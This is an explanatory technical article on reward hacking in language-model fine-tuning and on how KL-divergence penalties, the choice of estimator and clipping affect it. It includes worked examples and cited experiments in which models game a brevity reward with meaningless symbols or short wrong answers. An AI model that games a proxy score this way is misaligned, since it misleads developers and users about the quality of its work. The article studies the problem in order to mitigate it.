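# Reward hacking under different fine-tuning optimizers, and what KL-divergence penalties do about it

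## What is reward hacking, and where does the optimizer come in?

Reward hacking occurs when training raises a model's score while the quality that designers intended the score to measure stagnates or falls. It is common in fine-tuning, the stage after pre-training in which developers adapt a language model to a task or to people's preferences, because much of fine-tuning consists of maximising a score that a program computes. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2026) describes a small, clear case from an attempt to make an open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, answer more briefly. For each question, the researchers wrote down the shortest correct answer and set the reward to minus the difference in length between that answer and the model's response. The shortest correct answer to "Solve: 3 + 5 =" is "8", so any one-character response earned the top reward of zero, whether or not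 it was correct. After reinforcement learning on this reward, some of the models produced short strings of meaningless symbols.

Adding a check for correctness does not always help. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained small models on mathematics with a reward for correct answers, and then with the same reward plus a bonus for short responses. One problem asked for the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21. The model trained on correctness alone used 205 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) to reach the right answer, 4. The model trained with the bonus wrote eight tokens and answered 1.

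### Proxy reward and true reward

The policy is the language model being trained. Given a prompt x, the policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. Researchers measure how much the policy has changed by comparing it with the reference model, π_ref, a fixed model that is usually a copy of the policy from the start of training.

The true reward is the quality the designers want. They can rarely compute it, so training maximises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for it. In the brevity example, the true reward is something like "correct and short", and the proxy is length alone.

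Many proxies come from a reward model, a network that learns from preferences to score responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe in three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. The preferences are usually pairs of responses, one chosen as better than the other. Training fits the scores to these choices, with the probability that people prefer response A to response B modeled as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Some developers use another AI model instead of people to choose the better response.

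The other common source is a verifier, a program or model that checks a response, for example by running tests on code. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a typical verifier for mathematics, which gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise.

Each kind of proxy leaves out part of what makes a response good. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward model can learn to reward an authoritative tone or neat formatting, because these tended to win approval in its training data. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives the same reward of 1 to a sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning. The paper connects this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.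 Early in training, a higher proxy reward tends to go with better responses. Stronger optimization then moves the policy towards kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are unreliable. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls.

### When can a proxy be hacked?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem its first formal definition. Write J_proxy(π) for the average proxy reward that a policy earns and J_true(π) for its average true reward. The two rewards form a hackable pair, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

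J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each room equally. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner prefers the other two. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal exists, so the proxy is safe even though it is incomplete.

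Safe proxies of this kind are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that on the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. For a language model, the average reward is the sum of each response's reward times its probability, so the proxy and true averages are both linear in the probabilities, and each has one direction of steepest increase. Unless those directions coincide, some small shift of probability raises the proxy average and lowers the true one. On a finite list of policies, however, an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking always exists under a mild condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) states more carefully than the original paper does.

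By this definition, nearly every practical proxy is hackable, but that doesn't mean training will lead to hacking. The definition counts any two policies in the set that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, including policies that no training run would reach. It also counts good behaviour that the proxy scores low, though Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. They call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing a flawed reward led to hacking in five of nine settings. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a narrower version that is closer to what an experiment can check. It compares only the reference model and the policy that maximises the proxy, and tests whether the second scores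 higher on the proxy but is worse on the true reward.

### Objective, optimizer and stopping point

Whether a hackable reward gets hacked depends on the training run, which involves three choices that are easy to confuse. The objective is the quantity to maximise, which is the proxy reward minus any penalties. The optimizer is the procedure that searches for policies that score higher on the objective. The stopping point is where the search ends, such as after a fixed number of steps or at a target score.

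A comparison of optimizers can mislead if the runs also differ in their objectives or in how much they have optimized the proxy reward. Suppose one team uses reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and another uses a different optimizer without the penalty. A difference in hacking could come from either the objective or the optimizer. Even if the objectives match and both teams stop after 1,000 steps, one run may have reached a much lower proxy reward, and its model may show less hacking only because it has been optimized less.

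Two optimizers given the same objective can end with different policies, because in practice they don't both find its exact maximum, and more than one policy attains that maximum. If both found the maximum and only one policy attained it, they would end with the same policy, and the choice between them would affect only the resources needed for training.

Flawed rewards often give different outputs the same score. "8" and "#" earn the same reward for brevity, and a valid proof and a fabricated one can earn the same score from a weak checker. The objective doesn't favor either output, so the outcome depends on which one the search finds and reinforces. Training also normally stops well short of the maximum reward, so the result depends on the route the optimizer took. Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking without assuming anything about that route, because deep reinforcement learning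 often settles on suboptimal policies and varies a great deal between runs. Better optimization can also find exploits that weaker optimization missed. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a simulated running robot, for which Zhang and colleagues (2021) found a new cartwheeling motion that beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

None of this shows which optimizer should hack less. Evolutionary search, the main alternative to reinforcement learning considered here, has produced exploits too. In a 2002 experiment that Skalse and colleagues also cite, an evolved circuit picked up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillations.

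### How GRPO and PPO change a policy

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy-gradient methods, which try out responses and then make the better ones likelier. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a simple example. The policy first generates a group of responses to one prompt; the *DeepSeekMath* training run used 64. A reward model or verifier scores each of them. The algorithm then standardises the scores within the group, which gives each response i an advantage:

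A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The direction of the update is roughly the average of A_i · ∇ log π(y_i|x), where ∇ log π(y_i|x) is the change in the parameters that raises the log-probability of response i fastest. In the basic version, every token in a response has the same advantage. The policy then generates new groups, and the cycle repeats.

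Here is an invented group of four responses to "Solve: 3 + 5 =", scored with the brevity reward:

| Response | Characters | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | +0.92 |
| # | 1 | 0 | +0.92 |
| 3 + 5 = 8 | 9 | −8 | −0.36 |
| The answer is 8. | 16 | −15 | −1.48 |

The meaningless symbol gets the same advantage as the correct digit, and two correct responses lose probability. If the policy had not printed "#", this update would not have rewarded the symbol. If all four responses had earned the same reward, every advantage would have been zero and the group would have provided no training signal.

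This dependence on what the policy already produces is visible in ordinary training. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several responses, but not the chance that at least one of them was correct. That suggests the training mostly raised the probability of good responses that the model could already give. The same mechanism raises the probability of bad responses that score well. *DeepSeekMath* also notes that such algorithms rely fully on the reward signal, although about 20% of the labels are wrong even in PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of mathematical reasoning steps.

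*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps updates small by clipping. Once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one passes a limit, such as 1.2 for a token to reinforce or 0.8 for one to discourage, moving it further does not improve the training objective. PPO also trains a value function, a network that predicts how much reward to expect, and uses it to compute advantages, whereas GRPO uses the group's average.

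GRPO kept PPO's clipping, which compares the policy with its own recent version. This restrains each update, but many small updates can still move the policy far from the reference model.

### Measuring the distance from the reference model

The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a given prompt x it is

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

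The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise.

Suppose a reference model responds to a prompt with words 99% of the time and with symbols 1% of the time. After some training, the policy does each half of the time. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is then 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 ≈ 1.61 nats. The positive term comes from the symbols, which training has made 50 times as likely.

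Swapping the two models, so that the average runs over the reference model's responses, changes the divergence for the same pair to about 0.64 nats. In the order that fine-tuning normally uses, a policy that always responds with words has a divergence of only 0.01 nats from the reference model, and one that always responds with symbols has a divergence of 4.61. In the swapped order, the policy that always responds with words would have an infinite divergence, because it never uses symbols. The usual penalty can therefore be small when a policy abandons some of the reference model's habits, but it is large when the policy concentrates on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. It depends only on probability, so a brilliant response and a nonsensical one are penalized equally if they were equally rare to begin with.

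A KL penalty changes the objective by subtracting this divergence, multiplied by a weight β, from the reward. (Schulman and colleagues also tested a KL term, but theirs compared the policy with its previous version.) In the brevity experiment, the meaningless symbols appeared when β was zero or very small. They did not appear when Qiu and colleagues trained the same model without a penalty using evolution strategies, a method that adds random noise to the parameters and moves them towards the perturbed models that scored well. The experiment covers only one model and a very simple reward. It leaves open whether the optimizer matters when the objective and the amount of optimization are the same, and whether the penalty prevents reward hacking or merely slows down all learning.

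## What does a KL penalty do to the model that training aims for?

Without a KL penalty, training aims for the policy that earns the highest proxy reward. The penalty changes that target to a policy that balances proxy reward against staying close to the reference model. A short formula gives the probability of every response under this policy, so we can use the rewards and the reference model's probabilities to calculate how often a perfectly optimized model would produce a hack.

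### The penalized objective and its optimum

Take a single prompt, and write r(y) for the proxy reward of response y. The objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The first sum is the average proxy reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. Because the divergence is weighted by β, an extra nat of it lowers the objective unless it adds at least β to the average reward.

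The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) finds the best policy by turning the whole objective into a single KL divergence. Since r(y) is the same as β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Call their total Z. Dividing each of them by Z gives a proper probability distribution,

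π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β D_KL(π ‖ π*).

Z depends on the reward, the reference model and β, but not on the policy, so training can affect only the last term. That term is smallest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. The optimal probability of each response is therefore its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities of all responses add up to 1.

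*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus, using the condition that no small shift of probability between responses improves the objective at the optimum. There, r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] is the same for every response. A high-reward response is more likely than it was in the reference model, by enough that the penalty cancels its reward advantage.

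π* does not depend on the optimizer, so reinforcement learning and evolution strategies have the same target if they use the same reward, reference model and β. In the last equation, a policy's penalized objective is lower than that of π* by β times the policy's divergence from π*.

### Three answers and one hack

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives a good answer with probability 0.10, an ordinary answer with probability 0.899 and a hack with probability 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 5. Only the good answer has true value, so the expected true reward is the probability of the good answer.

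At β = 1, the formula multiplies 0.10 by e to get 0.272, leaves 0.899 as it is, and multiplies 0.001 by e⁵ to get 0.148. The total is 1.319. Dividing by it gives the third row of this table:

| | Good | Ordinary | Hack | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10.0% | 89.9% | 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 15.3% | 83.5% | 1.1% | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
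| β = 1 | 20.6% | 68.1% | 11.2% | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| β = 0.5 | 3.1% | 3.8% | 93.1% | 4.69 | 0.03 | 6.21 |

Relaxing the penalty from a very high β to 1 doubles the true reward from its starting value of 0.10. The true reward peaks at about 0.21 when β is 0.92, then falls back to 0.10 when β is 0.61. At a β of 0.5, the policy is worse than the reference model. The proxy reward rises the whole way, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

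The hack takes over abruptly because β sits inside an exponential. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that two responses become equally likely when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference model. In this example the hack overtakes the good answer at β = 4/ln(100) ≈ 0.87 and the ordinary answer at β = 5/ln(899) ≈ 0.74. To keep β above these values, a designer would need to know how rare the hack is and how far the proxy overrates it, and would usually know neither.

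A well-chosen β helps, but it doesn't correct the reward. The penalty limits how far the policy can move while the policy still maximises the same flawed score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" and recommends improving the score instead.

### Impossible, tied and rare responses

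If the reference model gives a response a probability of zero, the optimum does too, because zero times any number is zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, explains this through the penalty, which becomes infinite for any policy that gives such a response any chance of appearing. This rules out few hacks, because a language model normally gives every string of tokens at least a small probability. Most hacks are therefore rare under the reference model rather than impossible.

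Two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the reference model, since the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same number. In the ties described earlier, a flawed reward scores "8" and "#" equally. If "#" was a thousand times rarer than "8" in the reference model, it is still a thousand times rarer at the optimum with the penalty.

That holds for every β above zero, yet Qiu and colleagues saw meaningless symbols in the brevity experiment even with a very small β. If those symbols were much rarer than correct short answers in the reference model, as seems likely, the optimum would have kept them rare, so reinforcement learning probably stopped somewhere other than the optimum.

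The same reasoning applies to a verifier that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. When β is small, the optimum is nearly the reference model with its failing responses removed. If 1% of the reference model's passing responses exploit a hole in the verifier, so do 1% of the passing responses at the optimum. A policy that comes to pass mostly through exploits has therefore moved away from the optimum of its objective. With graded rewards, however, the optimum itself can consist mostly of hacks, as in the three-answer example.

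A policy that always gives the same response has a KL divergence of ln(1/p), where p is the response's reference probability, so rarer responses incur a larger penalty. For the hack, the divergence is ln(1000) ≈ 6.9 nats, and each further tenfold drop in p would add 2.3. At β = 1 the penalty is 6.9, more than the reward of 5. At β = 0.5 it is 3.45, which leaves a net score of 1.55, very close to the best possible score of 1.58.

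The KL penalty is smaller if the policy gives a rare response only some of the time. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, approximate the KL divergence in this case as α log(α/q), where α is how often the policy gives the response and q is its much smaller reference probability. They searched for token sequences that a reward model scored highly, and the best they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under their reference chat model. Giving that sequence 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and bring in very little reward. A KL penalty works well against gibberish of this kind. It does much less against hacks that the reference model already produces occasionally, or when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are not very rare.

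### From melodies to language models

The penalty predates its use on language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a prior policy, and credited earlier work by Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik. They trained recurrent neural networks to predict the next note of a melody or the next character in a text encoding of a molecule, then used reinforcement learning to reward melodies that followed rules of music theory and molecules that would make plausible drugs. The reference was a fixed copy of the original network. Their objective was the average reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence, so c had the same role as β.

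Their reason for the penalty was close to the modern one. They thought hand-written rewards often "cannot be fully trusted", but a model trained on data alone produced melodies that wandered. They also compared the KL penalty with a simpler method, which adds the log of the reference probability to the reward. The KL penalty adds this term too, along with a bonus for entropy, the spread of the policy's probability over responses. Without that bonus, the optimal policy always gives the same response. In the three-answer example at β = 1, that would be the ordinary answer.

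Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty to a large pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They trained a reward model on human choices between texts, and then used PPO to maximise

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

whose average over the policy's responses is the objective above. They gave three purposes for the extra term. It encourages variety, and it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is accurate. In their tasks about style it was also part of the definition of the task, because the people choosing between texts judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

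An accident during the project showed that the penalty guarantees little besides fluent language. A bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL term, so training still favored natural language but now rewarded the text that people would rate lowest. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon produced only that, in fluent prose, whatever the prompt.

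Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a target:

e_t = (KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t).

If the policy's KL divergence is 20% or more above the target, β rises by 2% at that step. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles in 35 steps. The targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text. For summaries, the researchers kept β fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

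A KL target sets β indirectly, and it can be just as badly chosen. In the three-answer example, a target of 0.5 nats leads the controller to a β of about 1, but a target of 6.2 nats leads it to 0.5, at which the model mostly gives the hacked answer. The controller can also react too late. In a test of PPO with adaptive β, *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports that the reward began to fall partway through training because the policy had moved so far that the penalty came to dominate. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) added a hard limit to adaptive β, discarding every run that ended above 20 nats because, in the researchers' experience, larger values coincided with repetitive reward hacking.

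Lambert describes KL divergence from a reference model as the most popular form of regularization in learning from human feedback as of 2026. It is less common in training on verifiable rewards, where some large runs have dropped it.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or on several responses if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that even a perfect reward doesn't prevent it, and that people rarely want a language model that can produce only one response, even if that response really is the best.

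In their account, the penalty turns the problem into Bayesian inference, the updating of prior beliefs using evidence. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence for each response, and the optimum π* is the posterior, the updated distribution. In the three-answer example, the prior odds of the hack against the ordinary answer are 1 to 899. At β = 1, the evidence multiplies them by 148, which brings them to about 1 to 6. At β = 0.5, it multiplies them by 22,026, which puts the hack ahead by more than 24 to 1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the same point, that a strong penalty means a modest update and a very weak one amounts to taking the reward as absolute truth.

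*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the mathematics was known from earlier work that treats control as inference. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure, which is useful for understanding reward hacking. The posterior may be the wrong target because the reward fails to capture what people want, or training may fail to reach the posterior. The first problem lies in the objective and would affect any optimizer, so only the second can differ between optimizers.

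Ziegler and colleagues had measured the second kind three years earlier. For a reward that a program could compute, they estimated the optimum by sampling many texts from the reference model and weighting them by exp(r/β). After training on two million texts, their policies still received clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence, but more training closed most of the gap.

The Bayesian reading doesn't correct errors in the reward model. If the reward model gives a hack a score of 5, that score counts as strong evidence for the hack, and updating on it correctly produces a policy that hacks. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

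### Does the penalty preserve diversity?

Korbak and colleagues also say the penalty preserves the original model's fluency and diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) formalizes this claim. If the reference model gives every response some probability, the optimal policy does too, and the paper concludes that the policy cannot collapse.

GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula to argue nearly the opposite, focusing on how large the probabilities are. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, the optimum makes the better response e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the worse one. The worse response still has a probability above zero, as the formal result guarantees, but in practice it will never be sampled.

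Their second argument is that when a verifier gives every correct answer the same reward of 1, a correct answer that the reference model rarely produces stays rare relative to the common ones, whatever the value of β. This property, which also keeps "#" rare relative to "8", limits unusual insights as much as unusual hacks.

To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Over a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. The penalty failed to preserve diversity in practice, but this result only partly fits the theory. At the optimum the two numbers would keep their original odds, so a mild preference for 1 should have stayed mild, and no run should have settled on 2. At least part of the collapse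 must have come from the training process. The abstract of the 2026 conference version, on the project page for *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), says that the objective causes collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". That is true of the optimum when β is tiny and rewards differ, but it doesn't explain why runs with equal rewards moved so far from the reference odds.

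Another explanation is the order of the two models in the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that averaging over the policy's own responses, as the usual order does, pulls training towards one type of solution at the expense of others. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this happens when the policy is too simple to match its target, and that a flexible enough model can match a varied target in either order. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the simple case with toy policies that pick each token based only on the previous one. With eight random starting models, training pushed the share of valid outputs towards 100% while their variety fell towards zero, and the policies ended up further from the intended distribution than other policies of the same kind. Large language models are far more flexible, but how closely they can match a given target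 is an open question.

Swapping the order of the two distributions in the KL penalty would be a poor remedy for hacking. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for that version as β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-answer example, the hack then makes up about 59% of the output at β = 2 and 80% at β = 1, compared with 1% and 11% under the usual penalty. The swapped penalty mainly discourages the model from abandoning common answers and does little to discourage it from adopting a rare one. Some GRPO implementations may have accidentally used something close to this penalty because of how they estimate the divergence.

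GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Their method, MARA, adjusts the rewards of responses that score above a threshold so that all of them are equally likely at the optimum. They tested it on open-ended questions with Qwen3-1.7B, scoring the results with the reward model used in training and with a second one. RLOO, a standard policy-gradient method, scored 15.56 on the training reward model and 1.28 on the second. The two versions of MARA scored slightly lower on the training reward model, at 15.42 and 15.33, but higher on the second, at 1.45 and 1.60, with standard errors of about 0.1. This suggests that MARA overfits slightly less to the training reward, though the second score is also only a proxy.

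MARA cannot distinguish a rare good answer from a rare hack. In the three-answer example with a threshold of 1, it makes the two equally likely at every β. At β = 2, each has a probability of 13%, so the hack is far more common than under the ordinary penalty. At β = 0.5, each has a probability of 31%, so the policy hacks much less often than one that hacks 93% of the time.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) instead applies the penalty only to the distribution of correct responses. The policy can then make wrong answers less likely without penalty, and is penalized only for changing the relative probabilities of correct ones. On mathematics problems, this gave better results than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength. "Correct" means that the verifier accepted the response, so an exploit that passes the verifier also counts as correct. The penalty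 would discourage the policy from shifting probability from honest solutions to that exploit.

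## How is the penalty computed, and do the details change the result?

The KL divergence in the objective is an average over every response the policy could give. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible responses of just ten tokens, so no program can compute the divergence exactly. Training code estimates it from the responses the policy generates anyway. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the code can run the policy and the reference model over the response, take the log of the ratio of their probabilities at each token and add up the results.

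The different ways to turn those ratios into a penalty aren't equivalent. One popular version applies a different penalty from the one in the objective, and another applies none.

### Three estimators

For a token that the policy has just generated, write ρ for the reference model's probability of that token divided by the policy's. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimates:

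k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½ (log ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

k1 applies the definition of KL divergence to a single sample. It has the right average, but it is negative for every token that the policy has made less likely, so individual samples vary a lot. k2 is never negative and varies much less when the models are similar, but its average is slightly wrong. k3 adds ρ − 1 to k1. Over the policy's own tokens ρ averages exactly 1, so the addition leaves the average unchanged while cancelling much of the variation. k3 is also never negative, because log ρ never exceeds ρ − 1.

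Here are two invented cases with a choice between two tokens. In the first, the reference model picks each token half the time, and the policy picks one of them 60% of the time. The second is the earlier example of words and symbols, reduced to one token each. Training has raised the symbol's probability from 1% to 50%.

| | Small change: average | Standard deviation | Large change: average | Standard deviation |
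|---|---|---|---|---|
| True KL (nats) | 0.0201 | | 1.61 | |
| k1 | 0.0201 | 0.199 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| k2 | 0.0199 | 0.004 | 3.94 | 3.71 |
| k3 | 0.0201 | 0.005 | 1.61 | 1.32 |

For the small change, the standard deviation of k1 is ten times the true value. For the large change, k2 is more than twice the true value. Schulman found the same pattern with pairs of normal distributions, where the bias of k2 grew from 0.2% to 25% as the true divergence rose from 0.005 to 0.5. He concluded that k3 was the best of the three.

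*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI used k1 for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, and that *DeepSeekMath* used k3. Schulman's post was about measuring a divergence, but a penalty also needs the right gradient, and the estimators rank differently by that standard.

### In the reward or in the loss

The older method subtracts β times the KL estimate from the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model's score usually comes at the end of the response, while each token carries its own share of the penalty. The program treats these penalties as constants, and the policy gradient makes heavily penalized tokens less likely. GRPO instead puts the estimate in the loss, which training minimizes, and differentiates it directly with respect to the parameters.

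Differentiating an estimate with the right average may seem safe, but the KL divergence depends on the parameters in two ways. They determine the value of the estimate on each response, and they also determine how often the policy gives that response. The full gradient therefore has two parts,

∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇ log π],

where k is an unbiased estimate and E is the average over the policy's own responses. An estimate in the loss supplies only the first part, and an estimate in the reward supplies only the second.

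Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what this means for each estimate. For k1, the first part averages zero, so putting k1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty, whatever the value of β. The second part is then the whole gradient, so putting k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. For k3, the first part is the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped. k2 gives the correct gradient in the loss, even though it is the only estimate with the wrong average.

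The choice between a word and a symbol shows how much this matters. Suppose training adjusts a single parameter, the log-odds of the symbol. The table gives the average gradient of the penalty with respect to that parameter. A positive number means the penalty makes the symbol less likely. The last column gives results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models with all four combinations.

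| | Policy uses the symbol 50% of the time | Policy uses it 99% of the time | Training in Shah and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward (correct) | 1.15 | 0.09 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | 0.66 | −0.89 | Collapsed |
| k3 in the loss | 0.49 | 0.98 | Stable |

The negative number means that k3 in the reward eventually pushes the policy further from the reference model. Once the policy uses symbols 99% of the time, a word is 99 times as likely under the reference model as under the policy, and k3 for that word is about 93 nats. As part of the reward, this heavily penalizes the policy for returning to normal behaviour, whereas k1 would give the same word a bonus of 4.6 nats.

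k3 in the loss is the standard GRPO penalty. In this example it starts out less than half as strong as it should be, and becomes strong only when the policy has nearly abandoned words. The swapped divergence has the same weakness, which is why it did so little to hold back the hack in the three-answer example. (For responses of many tokens the match isn't exact, because the loss also ignores how each token affects the divergence at later ones.)

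In practice the difference can be small. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics with β = 0.001, and k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at each level of divergence as the correct gradient. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the choice of method hardly mattered. In a second experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the two models started far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 in the loss made little progress. A long run that takes the policy far from its starting point may behave more like the second experiment, but Tang and Munos didn't test one.

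### What happened when researchers compared them

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems. They rewarded correct final answers and used β values between 0.05 and 1. With k3 in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every β. With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. The stable Qwen runs with k1 in the loss performed about as well as runs with no penalty, as the theory predicts.

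Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, scores were on average 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not part of the training. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the other subjects. Using k3 in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both parts of the gradient, also gave better results than using it in the loss alone.

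These experiments measured accuracy, not reward hacking. Two methods with the same β can also constrain the policy to different degrees. Accuracy fell as β rose, so k1 in the reward may have done better partly because it was the weaker penalty in these runs. In a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training with no penalty did best.

The penalty was more useful when the responses came from out-of-date copies of the policy, as they do in large training systems that generate responses and update the model in parallel. With β = 0.005, both stable versions prevented instabilities that appeared in this setting without a penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects GRPO's penalty for this by multiplying k3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. Differentiating the product restores the missing part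 of the gradient at each token.

### Clipping and moving reference models

Unlike a KL penalty, clipping compares the policy with a new starting point for each batch of responses. If every batch raised a token's probability by the usual limit of 20%, a token that began at 0.001 would pass 0.5 after 35 batches. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) shows that a limit on k3 between the new and old policies is equivalent to clipping with suitable settings. Clipping therefore differs from the penalty more in the model used for comparison than in the formula.

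*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% to encourage more exploration of unusual reasoning. The 20% limit restricts rare tokens most, since a token with probability 0.01 can reach only 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 is effectively free to rise. The change would also let a rare hack spread faster, taking 26 batches instead of 35 in the same calculation.

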